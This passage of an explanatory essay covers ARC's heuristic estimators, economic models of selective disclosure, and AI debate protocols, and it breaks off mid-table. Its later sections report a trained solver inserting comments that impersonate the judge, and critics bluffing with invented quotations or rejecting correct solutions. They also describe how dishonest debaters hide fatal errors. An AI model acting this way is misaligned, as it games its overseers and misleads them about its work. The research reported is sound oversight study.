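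The Chowla conjecture concerns a separate question, whether neighbouring numbers have unrelated scores. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Outwit Hidden Number Conspiracy* (2022) reported that Terence Tao had proved an easier version, and that Harald Helfgott and Maksym Radziwiłł had then obtained a stronger result.

A theorem about the total can protect the estimate if it gives explicit limits. If an estimator that respects proofs has a proof that S is within 0.001 of zero, it could not estimate S above 0.001, however many numbers with a score of +1 someone showed it. The clipped sum had no such protection because its provable limits were as wide as the swings. But heuristic arguments are meant for quantities on which nobody can prove tight limits. If the assumption of independence fails for such a quantity, the Alignment Research Center expects that some further heuristic argument would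 reveal why and correct the estimate, though it has no proof that such an argument always exists.

### ARC's reply

Christiano and colleagues conclude that an estimate is still a reasonable belief given its arguments, as long as nobody cherry-picked them. They also suggest that cherry-picking causes trouble only for "poorly behaved" quantities. Some counterpart of absolute convergence might distinguish these from other quantities, but they could not say how to define it, and were disappointed that a provable bound was not enough.

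The examples don't settle how unusual such quantities are. The sum of 10,000 terms is ordinary, yet the absolute values of its terms add up to 100 while the total is typically about 1. Units in a neural network also add up many positive and negative signals, and nobody has shown that a network's overall behaviour is free of the problem.

A searcher who can compute only a few terms of a very long sum, however, can barely move the estimate. For a sum of N terms, moving it by one standard deviation takes about √N selected terms, or 100 in the 10,000-term sum. The question of whether SHA-256 ever outputs all zeros involves 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Checking one input moves the estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, so moving it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ through such checks would take about 2¹²⁸ of them, far more than any computer could perform. Christiano and colleagues write that an argument for a revision of that size would be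 a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break such functions. To mislead an estimator about a quantity like this, a searcher would need arguments that each cover a vast number of inputs.

They state what they want from an estimator as a formal target. Suppose that an informal heuristic argument supports the value μ for a quantity X, and that experts would be very surprised by any large revision. It should then be possible to write the argument in the estimator's formal language, as π, so that

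for every set of arguments that includes π, the estimate of X is close to μ.

The other arguments in the set can be as misleading as anyone can make them. How close the estimate must be depends on the problem. For the number of twin primes up to N, the allowed revision should become negligible as N grows, because a larger revision would contradict a well-supported conjecture about how common twin primes are.

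An estimator could meet the target for any fixed list of problems by having the answers built in, so Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a large private set of test problems. They believed that every fully precise estimator that existed at the time would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

The 10,000-term sum shows how demanding the target is. The right initial estimate is zero, but once someone adds up only the 5,000 positive terms, no short argument can keep the estimate there, because the argument would have to compute almost the whole sum. ARC hopes that the quantities it cares about have short arguments that hold up better. Christiano and colleagues admit that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking caused similar trouble for arbitrary quantities, the target would be impossible to meet, and this would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic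 arguments".

The problem was still open two years later. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) list cherry-picked arguments among the main obstacles to finding a reasonable estimator in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They ask what the estimator should return for a sum when the argument computes all the positive terms and none of the negative ones. It could add up the positive terms, or it could be required to detect that they were selected.

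If an estimator adds up whatever terms it is given, some measure of quality should at least rank an argument built from cherry-picked terms low. The 2024 paper suggests surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for every computation it presents. In the 10,000-term example, the selected argument would receive 5,000 penalties, while an argument that explained in a few steps why positive terms predominate would receive only a few. These penalties would steer a search towards short explanations, but an estimator that received cherry-picked terms could still produce a wrong estimate.

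## Advocates who choose what evidence to show

A reader can sometimes undo the effect of selection. In the 10,000-term sum, the 5,000 positive terms raised the estimate to +50. A reader who knew that someone had submitted every positive term could infer that the other 5,000 were negative and get the exact total without computing any of them. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this kind of inference in models where an advocate cannot lie but can choose what to show.

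### Silence as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a sale in which the buyer does not know how good the product is. The salesman has N pieces of data about it and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He may report each piece exactly, report it vaguely or hold it back, but he may not misreport it. The assumption that he cannot misreport is realistic if the buyer can check claims in a demonstration, or if the law punishes false advertising.

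Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the salesman can prove which it is. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, which is 3, a salesman with a product of quality 4 or 5 would do better to prove it. Only salesmen with products of quality 1 to 3 would then stay silent. Those products average 2, so a salesman with quality 3 would speak up as well. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a salesman with quality 2 would also speak up. Only the worst product is left, so buyers can infer that a silent salesman has a product of quality 1. Economists call this unravelling.

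Milgrom proves that the salesman hides nothing relevant at any equilibrium of the game. The salesman could always show all the data, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. The buyer understands how the salesman chooses, so the buyer's estimates are right on average. Since they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The proof requires a buyer who acts on any relevant report. A buyer who decided to ignore the salesman would give him no reason to be informative, and Milgrom excludes that outcome as unreasonable.

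The buyer in this model is extremely sceptical. If the salesman reports only that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes the product just meets it. Milgrom notes that this equilibrium exists only if there is a worst case for the buyer to assume. The infinite sum in the previous section had no worst case, because its negative terms alone add up to minus infinity.

In a second version of the game, the buyer has time for only k of the N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst one reported. If the salesman reports fewer than k, the buyer assumes everything missing is as bad as possible.

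*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) describes when this kind of scepticism works. A single advocate may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the reader thinks strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what the advocate wants. Otherwise, even competition between advocates is not generally sufficient.

### One hundred values

Suppose a reader wants to know the total of 100 independent values, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. An advocate who wants the total to look high has seen all 100 and shows the reader ten that are +1. A naive reader counts the other 90 as 0 and estimates the total at +10.

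Another reader knows that this advocate always picks ten positive values at random and shows those. How should this reader's beliefs about the number of positives change? Suppose that the true number is p. The reader will see this particular set of ten only if two things happen:

- All ten values in the set are positive. This has probability C(p,10)/C(100,10), where C(p,10) is the number of ways to choose ten items from p.
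- The advocate picks this set out of all the sets of ten positives. There are C(p,10) of them, so this has probability 1/C(p,10).

When we multiply the two probabilities, C(p,10) cancels:

C(p,10)/C(100,10) × 1/C(p,10) = 1/C(100,10)

The result is the same for every p from 10 to 100. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other, so the relative odds of 40, 50 or 60 positives don't change. The reader learns only that there are at least ten positives, which was already practically certain, so the estimate of the total stays at 0 to many decimal places.

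The ten visible values still add +10, so the reader's estimate for the hidden ones must fall by the same amount. About 50 of the 100 values are positive, and the advocate has shown ten of them, which leaves about 40 positives and 50 negatives among the hidden 90.

The naive estimate of +10 would have been correct if the advocate had chosen ten positions without looking and all ten had turned out to be positive. The probability of that result would be C(p,10)/C(100,10), which rises with p, so the evidence would favour a high total. The ten displayed values and the calculations that establish them are the same whether or not the advocate looked first.

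Now suppose the advocate can show up to 60 values and always shows as many positives as possible. If it shows 48, the naive estimate is +48. But the advocate would have shown a 49th positive if there were one, so the reader can infer that there are exactly 48 positives and 52 negatives, which total −4. As in Milgrom's second game, an advocate who shows less than the limit has no better evidence left. If the advocate had shown 60, the reader would know only that there were at least 60 positives. The expected number would be about 61.4, and the estimate about +23.

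A heuristic estimator with the properties that Christiano and colleagues want could not make either correction. By linearity, its estimate for the total is the sum of its estimates for the 100 values. The ten computations have no bearing on the hidden values, so its estimate for each of those must stay at 0, and it must return +10. To return 0, it would have to lower its estimate for each hidden value to about −0.11 because of how the advocate chose the ten, and it has no information about that. For the same reason, it would return +48 in the other case, where the true total is −4.

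To make the corrections, an estimator would need beliefs about where an argument came from, which Christiano and colleagues say are needed for untrusted arguments. For the 48 positives, it would have to consider that an advocate with room for a stronger argument did not produce one. An estimator could do this if it received a description of the advocate along with the arguments.

### What the advocate knows and wants

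The estimate of −4 depends on the accuracy of the reader's information about the advocate. If the advocate could show only 48 values instead of 60, then showing 48 positives would mean that there were at least 48. The expected number would be about 52.5 and the estimate would be +5, so a mistake about the limit can change the sign of the estimate.

The reader also has to know how hard the advocate searched. Consider again an advocate who shows ten positives, picked at random from those found:

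| Values the advocate examined | Correct estimate of the total |
|---|---|
| 10 | +10 |
| 20 | about +3 |
| 100 | 0 |

The middle figure follows because 20 fair values with at least ten positives contain about 11.5 positives on average. A reader who initially thought the three cases equally likely would estimate about +1, since an advocate who examined only ten values would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding them all positive. But this reader still needs to list how many values the advocate might have examined and assign a probability to each number.

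When a computer searches over arguments about a neural network, someone could record how many candidates it considered. Counting the sound arguments of similar strength that it could have found in either direction would be much harder. With 100 values of known size, that number follows from the set-up, but nobody has a comparable count for arguments about a network.

In Milgrom's first game, the buyer can in effect verify even a salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Without that ability, a buyer can't tell a salesman who is hiding bad data from one who has no data. Suppose that in the example with five quality levels, the salesman has proof of the quality only half the time. If everyone with a product of quality 3 or more proves it when they can, the silent salesmen are those without proof, whose products average 3, and those hiding a 1 or a 2. Together, their products average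 about 2.6. A salesman who can prove quality 3 still gains by doing so, but one with quality 1 or 2 does better to stay silent, so the unravelling stops there.

Disputes over compensation raise the same difficulty. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who must decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff using only the evidence the two sides choose to submit. The arbitrator can verify each submission but not how much either side knows, and Shin concludes that the unravelling argument then "has no force". The arbitrator no longer learns everything the parties know, but can still decide sensibly. In some equilibria, a simple rule is enough, and it requires only probabilities for the facts that determine the right award.

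Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general model. When the reader is uncertain about what the advocate knows, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. The advocate reveals the facts in some cases and says nothing in others, depending on how the advocate's and reader's preferred actions change with the facts.

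If a buyer doesn't know what an advocate wants, the buyer may learn nothing from the advocate's silence. Suppose that every advocate can prove a product's quality, rated from 1 to 5, but half want the buyer to think it high and half want the buyer to think it low. The first group hides a 1 or a 2, and the second hides a 4 or a 5. The products whose advocates stay silent then average 3, the same as if nobody had selected the evidence. A buyer who knew which kind of advocate was silent would lower the estimate to 1.5 or raise it to 4.5, and would move it further as the unravelling continued.

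### The best of many results

Selection can leave the reader better informed. Suppose a researcher tests a treatment several times and reports only the best result, and the reader knows how many tests there were. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) find in *Strategic Sample Selection* that this result can be more informative than one picked at random, depending on how the random error in each test is distributed.

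If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten results lies 1.54 above the true value on average. A reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a random result, because extreme values are so rare under a normal distribution that the best of ten falls within a fairly narrow range. This standard deviation approaches zero as the number of results grows, but slowly, and is still 0.43 for the best of 100.

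Large errors are more common under an exponential distribution. If a single error has a standard deviation of 1, the error in the best of ten results has a standard deviation of about 1.24, so selection makes the reader's task harder even after the correction. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model maximum values, is the boundary between the cases where selection helps the reader and those where it harms. With Gumbel errors, picking the best of k results raises the reported value by a known amount, proportional to ln k, and leaves its spread unchanged. For a single reported result, let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. More selection always helps the reader if the logarithm of −ln F curves downwards (−ln F is logconcave), and always harms the reader if it curves upwards (−ln F is logconvex).

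Examiners rely on this effect when they let candidates choose what to answer. Di Tillio and colleagues give the example of the agrégation, a French competitive examination for teachers, in which a candidate draws two subjects at random and picks one. A strong performance on the chosen subject is weaker evidence of ability than it would be on an assigned one. But if the examiner takes the choice into account and performance varies in the right way, the grade can be more accurate than one based on a subject picked at random.

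The benefit depends on the reader's knowledge of the selection. For a single reported number with normal errors, and a reader with no other information about the treatment, the typical errors are as follows:

| What the reader sees | What the reader believes it to be | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | All ten results | 0.32 |
| The best of ten | The best of ten | 0.59 |
| One random result | One random result | 1.00 |
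| Either the best of ten or a random result | Each with probability ½ | 1.12 |
| The best of ten | One random result | 1.65 |

Selection helps the reader compared with seeing one random result, but seeing all ten would be better still if the reader had time. The advantage disappears when the reader is unsure whether any selection took place, as in the case with an error of 1.12. A small doubt does less damage. If the reader is unsure only whether a result is random or the best of two, the typical error is 0.96, slightly lower than for a result known to be random.

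These figures fit the general pattern in the economics literature. Di Tillio and colleagues find that their results hold under a little uncertainty about the number of tests, but that more uncertainty tends to harm the reader, though exactly when it does is an open problem. They also consider an "unwary" reader, who does not suspect any selection. This reader approves too many treatments, but if they were initially inclined to reject, a little selection can offset some of that caution and leave them better off. As the number of hidden tests grows, they end up approving everything, and the evidence becomes worthless.

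If the researcher decides how many tests to run, the reader can try to infer the number from the researcher's costs and aims. A reader who needs time to examine each result may even prefer to let the researcher choose which one to show. The researcher then has a reason to run many cheap tests to find a good result, and if the errors are normal, the reader gets an accurate result while examining only one number. But with Gumbel errors, the additional tests are wasted. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in an earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, call this a "rat race". The researcher pays for hidden tests because the reader expects them, and the reader's correction cancels their effect.

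People do not seem to make these corrections reliably. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played researchers and evaluators in a game of this type. The researchers selected evidence much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always gained from the ability to manipulate the sample. Researchers would not always gain if evaluators corrected fully for selection. In the 2018 analysis, a researcher can lose from selection when the evaluator was already inclined to approve.

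### Factors the reader has not thought of

Every reader so far, except the unwary one, could list what the advocate might have shown, even if some of the probabilities were uncertain. Economists use the term unawareness when someone has not thought of a possibility, and so has given it no probability, not even a low one. Unawareness can prevent unravelling from starting.

A buyer may know that houses can have bad wiring but never have heard of radon, a radioactive gas that can seep in from the ground. This buyer suspects a fault if the seller says nothing about the wiring, but doesn't notice if the seller says nothing about radon. A seller whose house has radon therefore loses nothing by staying silent about it. A seller whose house is free of radon gains little by saying so, since the buyer already values the house as if radon did not exist. In the example with five quality levels, the owners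 of good products started the unravelling by proving their quality, but here they have little reason to.

Milgrom and Roberts's result for a single advocate assumes that the buyer knows the relevant variables, and this one does not. Even if the buyer knew exactly what the seller wants and how thoroughly the seller had inspected the house, the buyer could still fail to ask about radon.

Heuristic arguments are exposed to this problem because an overlooked fact can overturn them. A reader with a list of the four corrections for fourth powers could notice that an advocate had presented only the two that raised the estimate, and suspect that the other two would lower it. But the same reader would not notice that the correction for remainders on division by 13 was missing unless they had thought of trying 13. For cubes, an advocate could keep the estimate at 100% just by leaving out Viète's identity,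 and a reader who had never seen an identity of that kind would have no reason to ask for one.

Someone who knows that they may be unaware of something can discount every argument from an interested source, but it is hard to decide by how much. Milgrom's buyer can assume the worst case because the report and the known range of the data define it. But a fact of unknown kind could move a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. A reader who always allowed for such a fact would have to reject the sound estimate for fourth powers along with the unsound one for cubes.

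A rival advocate can supply what the reader lacks. The owner of a radon-free house across the street has good reason to mention radon to anyone about to buy the other house. Milgrom and Roberts find that if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the reader's need to know the relevant variables in advance and to think strategically. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for several advocates is that, whatever the facts are, at least one advocate must want the reader to learn them. That advocate must also know the facts. If neither owner has heard of radon, competition between them will not bring it to the buyer's attention.

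## Setting a second searcher to find counterarguments

If one optimizer searches for arguments that raise an estimate, a second can search for considerations that lower it, like the owner of the radon-free house. Christiano and colleagues found a sum for which this safeguard fails, even though both sides search perfectly and every argument is correct.

### A lopsided sum

Their example is a variant of the earlier infinite sum X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …, again with s between 1/2 and 1. Each f(x) is now 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. f(x) still averages zero, so the default estimate for X is 0. For s = 0.6, X has a standard deviation of about 3.3.

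Two debaters take turns, computing one term per turn. One wants a high estimate and shows only 2s, while the other wants a low estimate and shows only −1s. Because terms shrink as x grows, each debater does best to show the earliest suitable term still hidden. After k turns each, the high side's terms reach to about x = 3k, since one term in three is a 2. The low side's terms reach only to about x = 1.5k, since two terms in three are −1s.

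Up to 1.5k, the debaters have between them shown every term, so that part of the estimate is fair. From there to 3k, the estimate includes all the 2s and none of the −1s. On average, this adds an excess of

(2/3) × [(3k)¹⁻ˢ − (1.5k)¹⁻ˢ] / (1 − s)

which grows without limit because s is less than 1. With s = 0.6 and 1,000 turns each, the lopsided stretch runs from 1,500 to 3,000 and contains about 500 2s. The average value of 1/x⁰·⁶ there is about 0.0099, so the excess is 500 × 2 × 0.0099, or about +10. That is three standard deviations of X. After 10,000 turns each, the excess is about +25.

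Neither debater makes a mistake, but a turn spent on a 2 moves the estimate twice as far as a turn spent on a −1 at a similar position, so the case for a low total takes twice as many turns to present. If the terms were +1 and −1 with equal probability, both sides would advance at the same pace and the estimate would converge to the true total. Debate can therefore correct the hand-picked sums when their terms are evenly balanced.

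Giving the low side two turns for every one the high side takes would also correct the lopsided sum. But setting that ratio requires knowing the proportion of 2s, and nobody knows the corresponding proportion for arguments about a neural network. A reader who understood how the debaters choose could instead infer that the hidden terms between 1,500 and 3,000 are all −1s, but an estimator receives only the arguments. Christiano and colleagues add that the debate's estimate of a related quantity with provable limits would oscillate forever.

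### Errors that neither side can locate

In the lopsided sum, counterarguments are easy to find, but the low side can't present them fast enough. Researchers studying debate between AI systems have run into the opposite problem, where a single counterargument would be decisive but nobody can find it.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 to train AI systems by having two of them debate a question in front of a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a pull request (a proposed change to a program) too large for a person to review in full. One AI system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes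 one step, which calls a library function, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can check which version it runs in a minute, without understanding the rest of the code.

This debate is recursive. At each stage, the opponent picks one part of the argument to dispute, and that part becomes the new topic. Following only the disputed parts is necessary because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument in steps small enough for a person to check may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own calculation is short. But this works only if the opponent knows which part to dispute.

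In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime, and splits the claim into three: it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. These ranges are enough because a composite number must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90. The last claim is false, since 8,051 = 83 × 97, and an opponent can find the factor by trial division. Now suppose the number is instead a 600-digit product of two large random primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it is composite, so both know that one of the claims about ranges must be false. Identifying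 the false claim requires finding a factor, and there is no known efficient way to do that. The opponent can only guess which range to dispute, and the dishonest debater splits that range again in the next round. With enough rounds, the opponent will almost certainly guess wrong at least once and miss the factor.

Unlike a hand-picked sum, which leaves things out, this argument contains a false step. But as with the overlooked identity for cubes, a searcher who finds nothing can't tell whether the argument is sound or the search was too weak.

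### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected and extended. It requires the opponent only to give honest probabilities instead of finding the error.

One player, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The answer "yes" is the current claim at the start, and each round then goes as follows:

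1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into a small number of subclaims, q. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities produces one combination, and the rule turns it into a provisional verdict on the current claim: 1 for true, 0 for false.
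5. If the prover said "too low", it receives the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the reverse, and if "about right", nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, along with the probability that the estimator gave it.

After d rounds of splitting, a human judge rules on the remaining claim, and that ruling replaces the provisional verdict in step 5. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the penalty for being wrong at the end exceeds the total reward available from all earlier rounds. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's opening probability agrees with the prover's answer.

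Suppose the pull request has three modules, all of which must work, and one contains a bug that neither player can locate. The estimator gives the code a 0 probability of working. It treats exactly one module as faulty, with each equally likely to be the one, so it gives each module a 2/3 chance of working. Every draw contains one faulty module, so the provisional verdict is always 0. This matches the estimator's opening probability, so the prover gains nothing in this round.

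The prover then picks a module and says that 2/3 is too low. If a person can test the module directly, the prover gains 1/3 when it works, which happens two times in three, and loses 2/3 when it fails, so the average gain is zero. In the recursive debate, a reviewer forced to name the faulty module would have been wrong two times in three.

### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest estimator can also exploit these modest probabilities. Suppose the code is correct, but the estimator claims that exactly one module is faulty. When the prover picks a module, the human test shows that it works, so the prover gains 1/3 for certain. With only one round of splitting, that gain is enough to expose the false claim. But if each module depends on three parts, each part on three smaller ones, and so on for ten rounds, the estimator can divide the probability of a fault among more parts each time.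 By the end, its probability for each part is wrong by only 1/3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

A prover who supplies redundant evidence does much better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover write enough tests to make the code's correctness likely even if the estimator doubts each test individually. Suppose there are three tests and any two are enough to establish the claim. To keep the claim at zero probability, the estimator has to assign probability 1 to at least two of the tests being misleading. It must then give at least one test a probability of 1/3 or less of being accurate, and the prover can gain 2/3 by picking that test. If every round has this structure, the estimator's probability after ten rounds is still wrong by at least (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58.

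The difference between the two cases is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and replace them with random answers such that each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be related in any way. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such pattern of errors,

P(the rule gives the wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × ε.

If three modules must all work, ρ is 3, because a different module can fail each time. If any two of three tests suffice, ρ is 1.5. The paper's own example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning a sixth of all the studies would remove the majority. If the studies to overturn are chosen at random from the favourable ones, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

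The 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found the mistake and corrected the definition, which now limits only the overall probability of error for each subclaim.

The main theorem has two halves, and they rest on different assumptions.

- Completeness: suppose that for at least a fraction 1 − γ of questions, the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its decomposition, and that for at least the same fraction the decomposition is ρ-stable throughout. An honest prover then receives an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. This holds against any estimator, however much computing power it has.
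- Soundness: for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is a margin that can be as small as we like. This needs no assumption about stability or about whether anyone can answer the subclaims.

A prover that answers correctly therefore receives more reward than one that often lies, as long as it has at least one stable decomposition of its argument. Training should lead it to use that decomposition. If all its decompositions are unstable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting its argument.

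Soundness requires extra computation. The estimator's program can have a size proportional to q × 2³𐞥 × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and it may consult the prover at each step. The factor of 2³𐞥 limits the protocol to a few subclaims per round. The margin η must also be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers. With ten rounds, 1/η² must therefore be at least about 7,500 if ρ is 1.5, and about 31 billion if ρ is 3.

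The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof starts with an estimator that assigns everything equal probability and corrects it whenever the prover could distinguish its probabilities from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, so the resulting program is small. But each correction uses the true answers, which take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody can carry out the construction. Whether ordinary training finds such an estimator is an empirical question.

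### Is ARC's sum stable?

With q subclaims, ρ is at most q, and it equals q when the conclusion depends on every subclaim being true. A mathematical proof has this form because one false step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and debate only claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

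Like the drug studies, the hand-picked sums combine many pieces of evidence, but they lack the studies' large majority. Suppose that of 10,000 terms, 5,050 are +0.01 and 4,950 are −0.01, for a total of +1. Changing the sign of only 50 positive terms would bring the total to zero. If we choose those 50 at random, each positive term has about a 1% probability of being wrong, yet the claim that the total is positive is certainly wrong. So ρ is about 101, compared with 4 for the drug studies.

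For the lopsided infinite sum, ρ grows without limit as more terms are considered, because each term adds to the amount that has to cancel while the total stays about the same. Its value is roughly the sum of 1/xˢ over those terms, divided by the size of the total. With s = 0.6 and a total of 3.3, a typical size, ρ is about 18 for the first 3,000 terms and about 190 for the first million.

Splitting the sum into halves does not avoid the problem. The prover could state a subtotal for each half, then for each quarter, and so on, with only two subclaims per round. But each total is right only if both its subtotals are, so ρ is 2 in every round. For 10,000 terms, reaching single terms takes about 13 rounds, and 2¹³ is again about 10,000. The prover then gains about as little from telling the truth as if the estimator had to guess which single term was wrong.

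Selecting positive terms would therefore not defeat the protocol, but a correct claim about the total would earn hardly any reward either. That is reasonable for a system that can decline to accept an argument, but a heuristic estimator always has to return a number, and the theorem doesn't show what that number should be.

Other heuristic arguments may be unstable for a similar reason. The estimate for Fermat's equation with cubes holds only if no identity links one solution to another. If one overlooked relation among thousands could overturn an estimate, the claim that no such relation exists has the same form as the claim that every module works. An argument is more likely to be stable if several independent lines of reasoning lead to the same estimate.

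### Training a critic alongside the advocate

Most experiments use a simpler arrangement than prover-estimator debate. One model proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and a weaker model decides whether to accept it. Earlier work gave the debaters more information than the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had models debate questions about short stories, which the judge could read only in the debaters' quotations. A checker facing a capable optimizer is closer to a judge who can see everything but understands less than the debaters.

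Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) set up this situation at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns from the scores that another model gives its answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself. Each problem had a known answer, but in the two runs with a judge, the researchers used these answers only for measurement.

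In the baseline, the solver was rewarded for convincing the judge, with no critic to argue against it. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and its reward for them rose as the judge accepted the solution less often. Another run used the known answers to set the reward, to show how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
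|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the judge's scores rise |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. More usefully, accuracy did not fall afterwards; developers without known answers could not tell when to stop. The comparison rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs with slightly different settings and a single run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

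Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to insert such comments, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

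Kenton and colleagues also had to restrain the critic. When they set no limit on the length of its critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbosity. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think the critic will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts the players. By their account, the solver in a concurrent experiment became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

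Even with the word limits, the critic did not become reliable. It was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely agreed that a solution was correct, because it earned no reward for doing so. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

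This became worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations. Allowing the solver a rebuttal nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge, though the rebuttals contained capital letters and accusations. Debate can therefore improve solutions without making the debaters honest. This matters for a heuristic estimator because its output depends on the arguments themselves, so a spurious counterargument could change it just as a spurious argument could.

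A separate test helps explain why the critic stopped improving. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained critics using the known answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could often detect an error but not convince the judge of it, which suggests that finding counterarguments was not the only bottleneck.

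### How much the critic has to search

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, for a total of more than 50,000 texts per question. A weaker model then scored them. Selecting the best-scoring solutions imitates an advocate's search, selecting the most damaging critiques imitates a critic's, and the two can be varied separately.

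They tried this on 28 questions: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a single critique reversed this effect, and a critique also reduced overfitting on the formal proofs. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. But using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy in any of the three groups.

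This seems to conflict with preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But the experiments differ in how far the advocate could search for convincing arguments. Training can discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, whereas picking from 50 solutions to one question can find such a trick only if the model already uses it fairly often. Kenton and colleagues also found that the solver's success at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than its mathematical skill did, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses from one problem to the next. A fixed critic may therefore be enough against a little selection but fail against a long search. Arcadia Alignment leave open whether optimizing the critic would help under stronger pressure,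 and they tested too few questions to detect a modest benefit.

A critic can also fail because the judge treats its objections in the wrong way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models, without training, on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. The critic was free to agree or disagree with the proposed solution. They compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave when it heard only the proposer's defence, using a score that weights the ability to recognize correct and incorrect solutions equally:

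| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|
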